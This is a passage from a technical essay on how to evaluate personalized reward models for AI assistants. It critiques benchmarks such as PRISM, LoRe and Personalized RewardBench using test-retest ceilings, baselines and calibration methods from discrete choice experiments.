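$$r = \frac{1+\overline{m^2}}{2}, \qquad h = \frac{1+\overline{m}}{2}$$

Since $m$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than $m$ itself, so $h$ is at least $r$. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so $\overline{m}$ is at most $\sqrt{\overline{m^2}}$, which is $\sqrt{2r-1}$. Therefore

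$$r \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

In the insomnia study, 79% of patients repeated their choice, so the best possible hit rate for that question was between 79% and 88%. It would be 79% if 58% of the choices were certain and the rest were coin tosses, and 88% if all the choices were equally predictable. Sampling error widens the range to about 76% to 90%.

Orme and Sawtooth Software use the same reasoning less formally. They say that if people repeat only 50% of their own holdout choices, a model that predicts 50% of those choices is doing about as well as it can. That is correct for two options, but Orme's sample task has four credit cards, and with four options the best possible hit rate could be as high as 68%. People who choose their favourite card 68% of the time and each of the others about 11% of the time would also repeat about 50% of their choices.

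The calculation fails if users remember their first answers and repeat them. Suppose true agreement is 70%, but a fifth of users do this. Observed agreement rises to 76%, and the range for the best hit rate moves from 70–82% to 76–86%. A good model would then seem to have more room for improvement than it does.

It also fails if the repeated questions are easier or harder than the holdout tasks. Ana picks a short plain response over a long technical one 83% of the time, but a short technical response over a long plain one only 69% of the time. If the developer repeats the easier question and uses the harder one as the holdout task, they would conclude from the repeats that the highest possible hit rate is 83%, when it is actually 69%. The simplest solution is to repeat a random selection of the holdout tasks.

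If the order of the options is swapped between repeats, as Orme recommends, someone who always picks the option on the left will keep switching between texts. A model that includes each option's position could still predict those choices. A developer who wants to predict preferences should therefore randomize the order and leave position out of the model.

Repeating exactly the same choices shows how well a predictor could do if it used everything in the text. A predictor that has only codes for length and style has a lower limit, and repeating the choices with new texts that have the same codes would show what it is.

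### What a personalized model has to beat

A hit rate also has to be compared with those of simpler methods on the same tasks. Beating each baseline rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Baseline | How it predicts Ana's choices | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | At random | The model knows something, perhaps only what most people like |
| One pooled model | With the same weights for everyone | It knows how Ana differs from the average |
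| Demographics | From facts such as her age and job | Her answers add something to those facts |
| Fixed questionnaire of equal length | From her answers to questions everyone gets | Adapting the questions to her helps |
| Hierarchical Bayes | From her answers and other users' choices | The new method uses this information better than the standard one |

In the 80/20 population, much of an apparent success can come from the average taste. For a choice between short and long, random guessing has a hit rate of 50% and the pooled model reaches 66%. A hierarchical model given the two groups reaches 70% after three answers from a user, and predicting from the user's exact weights gives 77%. If a developer compares the 70% only with chance, most of the reported gain comes from a preference that four fifths of the users share.

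The developer should match questionnaires by how long users take to answer them, because one open question can take longer than several choices. The pooled model should also have the same features as the personalized one. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from better features rather than better knowledge of the user.

### Turning stated prices into a prior

Choices are hardest to predict for a new user who has answered no questions. For such users, the Agentic-Priors method of Arcanjo and colleagues prompts a language model for amounts of money rather than logit weights, because utility has no natural unit in which the model could guess the weights. In the earlier commuter example, the traveller chooses between the train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. The language model estimates the value of an hour and how much extra the traveller would pay for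 the train or the car if all three took the same time and cost the same.

The method measures each attribute in standard deviations of its values in the survey, and sets the weight on cost to −1. If the traveller would pay $v$ francs to save an hour, the weight on travel time is

$$\beta_{\text{time}} = -\frac{v}{60}\cdot\frac{s_{\text{time}}}{s_{\text{cost}}}$$

where $s_{\text{time}}$ is the standard deviation of travel time in minutes and $s_{\text{cost}}$ is that of cost in francs. Suppose $v$ is 30 and the standard deviations are 60 minutes and 50 francs. An extra 60 minutes is then as bad as an extra 30 francs, so the weight on time is −0.6. These weights become the mean of a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 for every weight.

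A willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights, so the error scale cancels out of it. The language model's estimate that an hour is worth 30 francs therefore doesn't show how consistently the traveller acts on that value. Setting the weight on cost to −1 assumes a particular level of consistency, and if that assumption is wrong, the prior's predictions will be too confident or too cautious.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, six from choice experiments and one of real trips in London. They set aside 100 users from each, shuffled each user's tasks five times, and each time held out three tasks and revealed the others one by one. The language model was Qwen3-32B, which is fairly small and open-weight. One set of its priors used only a description of the task, and another also used what the survey recorded about the user, such as age and income. For credit cards, where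 the data disguised the real amounts, the model rated each feature from −100 to 100 instead of giving a price.

The table gives hit rates, in per cent, for predictions made before the user has made any choices. For in-context prediction, the language model received the user's details and predicted the choices directly. The hierarchical Bayes model had the user's details and the choices of hundreds of other people.

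| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Agentic-Priors, task only | Agentic-Priors, task and user | In-context prediction | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
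| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

When given the user's details, Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The gain was largest for London trips, partly because the baseline was weak. The uninformed prior is centred on zero and tends to favour options with extreme attribute values, so its hit rate there was below the 25% expected by chance. Agentic-Priors still beat chance on that dataset by 37 points.

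On six of the seven datasets, the task description improved the language model's predictions more than the details about the user did. The user details significantly raised the hit rate for Swissmetro, London trips and beer. On the other four datasets the hit rate was lower with them, significantly so for credit cards. A prior based only on the task makes the same predictions for everybody, so its gain over the uninformed prior is not evidence of personalization.

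The estimate that the prior is worth six to forty surveyed people comes from fitting hierarchical Bayes models to random surveys of increasing size and finding the size at which their log-loss became better than that of Agentic-Priors. In hit rate, they overtook it with about six people at most, except for beer, where it took about 65, with a very wide margin of error. The low end of the log-loss range comes from Chinese car buyers, for whom the prior's log-loss (1.150) was slightly worse than the uninformed prior's (1.100). The prior still counted as worth six people because a hierarchical model fitted to so few is badly overconfident. Since the estimate goes no higher than forty people, a developer who already has choices from 50 users would do better to use those.

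### Good guesses, bad confidence

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each amount, so that each weight could have its own standard deviation. The ranges were much too narrow. On Swissmetro, six choices reduced the log-loss only from 0.883 to 0.842 with a prior based on these ranges, compared with 0.853 to 0.624 with the prior that had a standard deviation of 1. The ranges had to be about 16 times as wide before the log-loss fell as fast.

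A narrow prior gives the language model's guess as much weight as a large amount of data. When two options differ by one unit on an attribute and are equally likely to be chosen, the user's choice adds 0.25 units of information, so a prior with a standard deviation of 1 counts for as much as four such choices. A prior with a standard deviation of one sixteenth would count for as much as 1,024, and six real choices by the user would hardly change the estimate.

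Setting the prior from the spread of eight language-model answers did not help. After six choices, this prior had almost the same hit rate as the standard method (72.1% against 72.4%) but a worse log-loss (0.765 against 0.624). The spread shows how much the language model's wording and sampling vary, and the model may give nearly the same amount eight times and still be wrong about the user.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in the earlier *AutoElicit*, had language models state a standard deviation as well as a mean for each weight in a linear model, unlike Agentic-Priors. They rephrased the two parts of the prompt ten times each, which gave 100 combinations, and averaged the resulting distributions into one prior. They tested it on an artificial dataset and five medical ones. One medical task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, using data from sensors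 in their homes. With the AutoElicit prior, the model needed only about 15 labelled examples to match the best accuracy it reached with an uninformed prior, which would have saved 220 days of data collection. The dataset for this task was private, so the language model could not have memorized it.

Medical risk differs from taste, however, because the same weights are supposed to hold for every patient. When Arcanjo and colleagues adapted AutoElicit to choices, it had a significantly higher hit rate than Agentic-Priors on Swissmetro and a lower one on London trips, electric cars and beer. AutoElicit may have done worse on London trips because it does not ask about intercepts, such as the general appeal of driving over walking. Its confidence was a more consistent problem, since its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets. For credit cards, its log-loss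 of 0.758 was worse than a coin toss would get, even though its hit rate was 66.1%.

### Letting the language model predict directly

A developer could skip the prior and the choice model and ask a language model directly what the user will choose, as GATE does. In Arcanjo and colleagues' experiment, this approach was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors and never significantly better. On four datasets, the gap widened as the user made more choices, because the language model's predictions improved less with those choices than predictions updated by Bayes' rule.

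Capstick and colleagues found a possible reason. They asked GPT-3.5 for predictions at random points and fitted a linear model to them to estimate the weights it seemed to be using. They then gave it 25 examples and repeated the procedure. The new weights were close to a proper Bayesian update of the old ones on the diabetes dataset, but not on the heart disease dataset. On two other datasets, GPT-3.5's predictions no longer followed a linear model.

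*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Value in Health*) tested whether GPT-4 could directly predict patients' choices between cancer treatments. Each question offered two treatments, described by expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 saw a patient's answers to 28 questions and predicted the answers to 20 others. It was right 70.5% of the time when every patient had the same 28 questions and 69.9% when the questions were random. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five answers to 64% with ten, and then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the treatments differed more noticeably.

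The accuracy of 53% after five answers is surprisingly low. Most patients presumably prefer to live longer and pay less, so a pooled model with no answers from the patient might well do better. The 70% is harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues compare it with the accuracy of surrogates, who decide on a patient's behalf. For a reward model, the more relevant comparison is with a hierarchical Bayes model fitted to the same 28 answers.

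The 50 patients were also synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated them from the answers of real patients with a history of cancer, so GPT-4 was predicting the output of a simulation. Real patients might be less predictable, for instance because they might tire over 48 questions.

These experiments used language models that are weak by current standards, and Arcanjo and colleagues ran theirs with reasoning turned off. A current model might learn much more from a user's choices. A developer would still need to compare it with the hierarchical Bayes baseline to find out, and to use log-loss to check whether its probabilities are accurate.

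### More informative interviews, equally good predictions

The strongest way to test an adaptive interviewer is to compare it with fixed questions on the same topics, put to a separate group of people. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, ran this comparison on American homeowners, working with a company that sells windows and doors. They randomly assigned people to an interview by GPT-5.1, which could ask follow-up questions, or to fixed questions answered aloud on the same platform. The final samples were 139 and 154 people, respectively. Professional interviewers questioned a separate group of 24. Each of the three conditions would cost about $5,000 at market prices.

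People spoke for an average of 8.1 minutes with the AI interviewer, 4.3 minutes when answering the fixed questions and 11.3 minutes with a professional. Deng and colleagues used a language model to extract customer needs from the transcripts, such as confidence in the quality of installation, and grouped similar ones. The AI interviews revealed 238 needs, the fixed questions 188 and the professional interviews 109. Most of the AI interviewer's advantage over the professionals came from its lower price. In random samples of 24 interviews, the AI interviews revealed about 112 needs, close to the number from the professional interviews, while the fixed questions revealed 76.

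The counts are probably too high, since the list includes "cost-efficient window and door replacements" and a "desire for a cost-effective solution for window replacement" as separate needs. Longer transcripts contain more ways of saying the same thing, so some of the AI interviewer's lead over the fixed questions may come from counting the same need more than once.

Deng and colleagues then gave a Gemini model each participant's data and had it predict that person's responses to marketing material that the interview had not covered. Participants had rated two mailers and two commercials on five-point scales and ranked two sets of three advertising claims. For the ratings, accuracy is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when every prediction is at the opposite end of the scale. For the rankings, the table shows the share of claim pairs that the model put in the right order, converted from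 the correlation that Deng and colleagues report.

| Participants | Data given to the model | Accuracy of ratings | Pairs of claims in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Demographics | 0.726 | 63% |
| Fixed questions | Demographics, interview and traits | 0.742 | 67% |
| AI interviewer | Demographics | 0.731 | 66% |
| AI interviewer | Demographics, interview and traits | 0.743 | 67% |

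With the full data, predictions were equally good for both groups, so the additional needs that the AI interviewer uncovered evidently did not help much in predicting these responses. The study could have missed a modest benefit, though, because the improvement over predictions from demographics was small. For ratings, it was about 0.05 points on the five-point scale in the AI group, which was not statistically significant, and 0.06 points in the other group. Even this small improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the interviews, because the full data also included questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness.

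The ratings also lack a pooled baseline. If people's ratings were evenly spread over 2, 3, 4 and 5, predicting 4 for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.75, slightly higher than any in the table. Comparing the Gemini model with a baseline that predicts each item's median rating among the other participants would show whether the model captured anything about individuals that affected their ratings.

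These results suggest that developers of personalized assistants could use an AI interviewer to find attributes that a list might have missed, and choice tasks to learn how much each user cares about them. Another part of the study supports this. When the Gemini model also saw how a person had responded to the other mailer or commercial, and the person's reasons, the accuracy of its ratings in the AI group rose from 0.743 to 0.787, nearly four times the gain from the interview and trait questions together.

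Some of this gain may come from learning how generously each person rates things. Generosity can't affect a ranking, since everyone has to put one claim first and one last. Seeing how a person had ranked the other set of claims raised the share of pairs in the right order only from 67% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

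## What personalized reward models are tested on now

The usual test of a personalized reward model is also a hit rate on held-out choices, which researchers call pairwise accuracy. They usually split the users in half. For "seen" users, the model trains on some of their choices and predicts others. For "unseen" users, the shared parts of the model stay fixed, and the model gets a few choices from each person before predicting the rest. The test on unseen users is closer to what an assistant faces when somebody new signs up.

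### Three datasets

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets that later papers have adopted. Its model is built much like PReF, with shared base functions and personal weights.

PRISM combines a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries with 8,011 live conversations between them and 21 language models. Many of the conversations are about values or controversial subjects. Participants scored several responses at a time on a scale up to 100, and researchers use the scores to form pairs of responses. Some pair only the highest- and lowest-scored responses from each exchange, while others form every possible pair and drop those with similar scores. Both methods remove close comparisons, so the remaining choices are easier to predict than the ones an assistant often has to make.

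PRISM has very few choices per person. Bose and colleagues kept people with at least six conversations and used half of each person's data for fitting, which left an average of 3.87 choices per unseen user. Even with four closely balanced choices and only one unknown weight, that weight's standard error would be about 1, nearly as large as Ana's weight of 1.2 on short responses.

Reddit TL;DR has the opposite problem, with many choices from few people. Workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons labelled about 4,000 pairs each. Researchers reveal only 50 choices per unseen user, which leaves a very large test set, but it covers just 20 people. These people were also doing a labelling job, so their choices may reflect how they understood the task more than what they like to read.

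PersonalLLM uses simulated users and contains no human choices. It has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models scored every response. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten scores. In the most diverse setting, nearly every user agrees with just one of the ten models. A user always prefers the response with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest, so a repeated question would always get the same answer and a perfect model could reach 100% accuracy. The simulated users also fit LoRe's assumptions exactly, because their rewards are weighted sums of a few shared functions. PersonalLLM can test whether an algorithm recovers such weights, but not how well it predicts people's choices.

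### Three tests of the same method

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of unseen users' choices in PRISM, ten percentage points more than a pooled Bradley–Terry model. That is a surprisingly large gain from four choices per person, and two later papers did not find it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduced VRF, which describes each user by a probability distribution instead of a single set of weights. VRF moves its predictions towards 50% when the base functions disagree about a pair. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced meta reward modeling (MRM), which learns starting weights that one small update can adapt to a new person. Both papers also ran LoRe on PRISM.

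| Accuracy on unseen PRISM users | Pooled model | LoRe | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe paper | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| VRF paper | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| MRM paper | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |

In both reruns, LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model. Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model, which might explain their result. But Cai and colleagues took their features from the same family of pretrained reward models as Bose and colleagues did, and divided the users in much the same way. The cause of the difference is unclear, so for now the 71% is weak evidence that four choices are enough to personalize a reward model.

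The new methods gained only 1.4 and 0.7 points over the pooled model, so most of what these models can predict on PRISM seems to be preferences that people share. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% for MRM with newer features, but most of the methods it was compared with did not use those features.

### What four papers leave out

The reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a language model that reads three of a user's earlier choices, writes a description of the user, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores the responses against them. The table shows which tests from choice experiments each of the four papers reports.

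| Method | Repeated choices | Noise ceiling | Log-loss or calibration | Design efficiency | Results by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | No | No | No | No | No |
| MRM | No | No | No | No | Worst 10%, 20% and 50% of users |
| VRF | No | No | Yes | No | Three groups, by uncertainty |
| P-GenRM | No | No | No | No | 50 groups with similar preferences |

Without repeated choices, nobody knows how good 65% accuracy is on PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues found people in that dataset who gave very different scores to exactly the same response, so the best possible accuracy is below 100%, but it could be 70% or 90%.

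The same gap affects *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026), which ranked language models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous responses. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, but 0.43 with Elo ratings calculated from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most users. However, the average user had 59 queries across 20 models, so each model appeared about six times, and a ranking based on so few votes would be very noisy even if everybody had the same taste. Splitting each user's votes at random into two halves and ranking the models from each half would show how consistent each user's ranking is.

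Of the four, only Lee and colleagues check whether the predicted probabilities are right. On PRISM, VRF's log-loss was 0.635, compared with 0.686 for the pooled model and 0.693 for a coin toss. Its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct predictions, fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On Reddit TL;DR, with 150 training choices per seen worker, VRF predicted 62.9% of choices correctly, but its log-loss was 0.720, worse than a coin toss. A model with the same accuracy that assigned a probability of 62.9% to every prediction would have had a log-loss of 0.66.

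These calibration results compare VRF only with the pooled model, and Lee and colleagues did not rescale the pooled model's log-odds first. Some of VRF's advantage may therefore come from making less confident predictions for everyone. LoRe could have its own calibration problem, which accuracy would not reveal. Its weights for each user must be positive and add up to one, so they cannot all shrink together. LoRe can therefore represent somebody like Carla, who has Ana's tastes but chooses more randomly, only by mixing base functions that partly cancel each other out.

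Measuring design efficiency would also be useful, even though the questions in these datasets are fixed. On PRISM, VRF has twelve base functions whose weights sum to one, which leaves eleven weights to estimate. In Lee and colleagues' version of the data, the average unseen user provides 9.6 choices, too few to determine all eleven weights, so part of the estimate has to come from other users. The information matrix would show which part.

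### Hard users or few answers?

Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the users on whom each method does worst. This is a good idea because an average can hide poor accuracy for some users. They designed MRM's training to give extra weight to "hard-to-learn" users. On PRISM, MRM's accuracy for unseen users was 37.9% for the worst tenth and 53.2% for the worst half.

Chance alone could produce these numbers. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each user has nine test choices, about the average in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM. The worst tenth of users would then have an average accuracy of 37%, and the worst half 53%, just from bad luck. Cai and colleagues may have had a different number of test choices per user, but these figures are close enough to theirs that their result is no evidence that some users are harder to predict than others. If chance also makes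 some users look harder to predict during training, the method gives extra weight to people whose answers happened to be noisy.

Zhang and colleagues divided their PRISM test choices into 50 groups by the preferences that P-GenRM had inferred. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points in groups of the median size, 105 choices. The lack of variation beyond chance supports their conclusion that P-GenRM does not neglect unusual preferences, but they could have missed moderate differences because the groups were so small. Reddit TL;DR is better suited to detecting such differences because it has more than a thousand test choices per worker, enough to measure one person's accuracy to within about three points.

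P-GenRM has the strongest results of the four on real people's choices. On a filtered set of Chatbot Arena votes from 131 users, it reached 72.7%, compared with 67.2% for a pooled model. On a filtered version of PRISM, it reached 65.3%, compared with 63.3%. Averaging 16 scoring attempts with scores based on eight similar users raised these figures to 75.9% and 68.1%. Scores from similar users alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%, which suggests that the person's own choices matter.

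However, P-GenRM's accuracy grew oddly with the number of earlier choices. On the Chatbot Arena data, it was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two choices, P-GenRM did worse than the pooled model, which uses no information about the user. A hierarchical Bayes model would avoid this because it starts from the population average.

### Personalized RewardBench

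Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) designed *Personalized RewardBench* so that personal fit, rather than general quality, decides which response is better. They started from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people had posted on StackExchange websites, each with a longer account of what the person needed. A language model had extracted a rubric from each account, usually with about five points, and people had checked the rubrics. For each question, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write one response that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. A reward model should prefer the response that follows the rubric in each of the 2,830 pairs.

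Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. Ma and colleagues had the unsatisfactory responses rewritten. The table shows the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

| Rating | Follows the rubric | Violates the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the personal rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

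The two responses differ greatly in personal fit, as intended. Ma and colleagues describe them as equivalent in general quality, but the responses that violate the rubric are 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on all three general ratings. A reward model could use this difference in general quality to beat chance without any information about the user.

The next table gives the accuracy of several general models and four personalized ones. The personalized models are VPL, the rival to PReF; GPO, which predicts a new preference from previous ones; PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of typical users; and SynthesizeMe, which has a language model write a persona.

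| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

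The best result was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses. The personalized models mostly did worse than the general ones. This is weak evidence against personalization, because Ma and colleagues withheld the user's profile in these runs, and each user has only one question, so there were no earlier choices to learn from. They also had to rebuild some of the personalized models to run them. PAL, for instance, normally learns a separate set of weights for each user, and they replaced this with a network that predicts the weights.

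Without a profile, a reward model can only guess what somebody asking this question probably wants, so the 75.94% measures how accurate a good guess can be. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct rubric and the profile, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They treat the gap of more than 20 points as room for better personalization. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, because a person's history might not reveal what they want from a new question. For example, if Ana's sourdough fails and this leads her to ask why bread rises, her old questions about grammar won't help a model work out what she wants.

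Ma and colleagues also tested models with the profile, which consisted of up to ten of the user's earlier posts. Adding the raw posts made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned the posts into a predicted rubric, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than they had without a profile. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases for the personalized models in the table and a pooled model of the same size, but the highest score was 70.5%, below Gemini 3 Flash's score without a profile.

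Another concern is that the two kinds of response might differ in style. Classifiers given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" told the two kinds apart 61% to 65% of the time, about as well as some of the personalized models. Ma and colleagues consider this too low to matter. They have better evidence from rewording all the responses, which changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

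The people who asked the questions never saw either response. The benchmark assumes they would choose the one that follows their rubric, which is plausible when the other response avoids every point on it. But pairs this different cannot test the trade-offs that make up most of a choice experiment, because no pair would make Ana give up one thing on her list to get another. With only one question per person, the benchmark also cannot show whether a model has learned anything about her that would carry over to the next question.

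### Does higher accuracy lead to better responses?

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy does not directly reflect the quality of the responses a user will get. Ma and colleagues tested the connection between accuracy and response quality with six general reward models and two common ways of using them. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses (16 in this test), and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores higher. In both cases, a small language model wrote the responses and a larger one judged how well they satisfied the user's rubric.

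| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy on Personalized RewardBench and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For two older benchmarks, based on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will perform in practice.

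Six models are far too few to support this. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.26 would occur 33% of the time, and one of at least 0.37 would occur 25% of the time. The result also depends heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, which was the least accurate model but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on about a thousand pairs per subject. Using more pairs makes each accuracy estimate more precise, but they would need more models to measure the correlation.

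The comparison with the older benchmarks is also uneven. The final responses answer the new benchmark's questions, and the judge uses its rubrics, whereas the older benchmarks involve different people and questions. Because of this overlap, the new benchmark should predict the outcome better.

A reward model can do fairly well on fixed pairs and still make a language model worse when used for PPO training. Before this training, the small language model had an average score of 0.136. Training with Skywork 3B or InternLM2 20B lowered it to 0.093 and 0.077, respectively, although both reward models were right on about two thirds of the fixed pairs. Developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behavior during training, but Ma and colleagues set this penalty to zero. The model may therefore have learned to give strange responses that the reward model wrongly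 scored highly. The fixed pairs contain only sensible responses, so they would not expose this weakness.

The other papers have similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average rating for personal fit from three language-model judges rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, above the 3.16 of a model almost nine times its size. But Zhang and colleagues did not train another copy with a pooled reward model, so the gain could come from changes that any user would have liked. Lee and colleagues did include a pooled model. They had GPT-5.1 read a user's profile and predict whether that user would prefer the response selected by VRF or the one selected by the pooled model. VRF did better on this test than the other personalized methods. This comparison is fairer, but it relies on GPT-5.1's predictions of what users would like. Bose and colleagues note that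 the people in an existing dataset are no longer available to judge new responses. PReF's test is still unusual because its 28 volunteers read the responses chosen for them. They preferred the personalized response 67% of the time.

### Checking predictions against real behavior

Choice modellers say a model has external validity if it predicts what people do when the choice is real, which is a harder test than predicting more survey answers. For example, researchers could ask people to choose between hypothetical vaccines, use the weights fitted to those choices to predict who will accept the vaccine their clinic offers the following month, and then check who did.

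A hit rate can be misleading in this test too. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people accept the vaccine. The model predicts that 800 will, and is right about 595 of them. It correctly identifies 85% of the people who accepted but only 32% of those who refused. Overall it is right 69% of the time, while predicting that everyone would accept would have been right 70% of the time. Researchers should therefore report the results for the two groups separately.

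Predicting the total correctly, as the BART forecast did, is also not enough, because individual users would still get the wrong response even if the errors cancelled out in the total.

PRISM is closer to real use of an AI assistant than a survey with invented questions, because its participants had live conversations. But they were taking part in a study and scored several responses at once. In normal use, a person sees one response and reacts to it, for example by copying it into an email, asking for a shorter version, asking the same question again or giving up.

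A developer can use these reactions to test the weights from an earlier interview. If Ana has a weight of 1.2 on short responses and Ben has 0.12, Ana should ask for shorter versions of long responses much more often than Ben. The developer randomly varies the length of some responses and checks whether users with larger estimated weights react more strongly. The variation has to be random because long responses usually answer harder questions, which people might follow up on anyway. If everybody reacts equally, the differences measured in the interview don't carry over to ordinary use. If the reactions follow the order of the weights but are weaker than predicted, the weights may be right and only the error scale different.

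A developer can test whether personalization helps by randomly giving users either the response that their personal reward model ranks first or the one that a pooled model ranks first. If personalization reduced rewrite requests from 20% to 15% of responses, the developer would need about 900 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many came from the same users.

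Behavior is an imperfect measure of what people want. Ana might copy a response that flatters her or contains an error she hasn't noticed, and if she doesn't ask for a rewrite, she may be satisfied or may have given up. The developer could ask a random sample of users a day later, when they have had time to find out, whether the response did what they needed.

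## A minimum set of tests and what it costs

Few papers on personalized reward models report repeated choices or the efficiency of their questions. Choice researchers have had guidance on what to report since at least 2011, and reviews of their studies show how effective that guidance has been.

### What choice researchers should disclose

The International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research (ISPOR) published a ten-item checklist in 2011, with items including the research question, the attributes and levels, the choice tasks and the experimental design. Later ISPOR reports give detailed advice on design, data analysis and how preferences differ between people. Some researchers plan a whole study around this guidance, as in *Establishment of a value assessment framework for orphan drugs in China*.

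Ride, Goranitis and colleagues (2024) developed the DIRECT checklist in *A Reporting Checklist for Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*. It covers only what authors should report. They took 313 candidate items from earlier publications, cut them to 48 and asked 45 experts to rate those. The final version has 26 items. Authors should report the type of design, the effects it can estimate, the number of choice tasks and where the design came from. They should also report any randomization, such as the order of the options, and explain their choice of model.

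DIRECT includes much less on validity. One item covers whether authors removed any respondents and why, for instance for failing a rationality test. No item requires authors to run such a test, repeat a question or hold out any choices. In the supplementary material, Ride and colleagues say they take no position on whether removing respondents is appropriate.

The checklist also leaves out some useful details about the design. An earlier draft included properties such as D-efficiency, but the final item covers only the type of design. Another candidate item was whether researchers had checked that their design could separate the effects they wanted to estimate. Ride and colleagues dropped it because only 31% of the experts rated it highly. Developers who work with AI responses should still do this check, because the attributes of these responses often overlap.

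### How often published studies comply

Many choice experiments report no validity test. *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 301 health studies from 2013 to 2017. Of these, 63% either did not test internal validity or did not clearly report testing it, and 17% used a dominated option, compared with 49% of studies from 2001 to 2008. Two studies tested transitivity, and seven compared their results with real behavior. Tervonen and colleagues found somewhat more testing in studies from 2015, 49% of which included at least one test of how people chose.

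Reporting on design has become worse in some respects. In Soekhai and colleagues' review, 49% of studies did not make clear whether their design could estimate interactions, up from 7% in 2001–2008. They suggest that researchers may leave this out because software now generates the designs. In *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics*, Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues found that most recent studies use D-efficient designs, but most of those studies do not report the assumed weights, which a reader needs to recalculate the D-error. In *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,279 studies from 2018 to 2023 and also concluded that researchers too often fail to report designs and validity tests.

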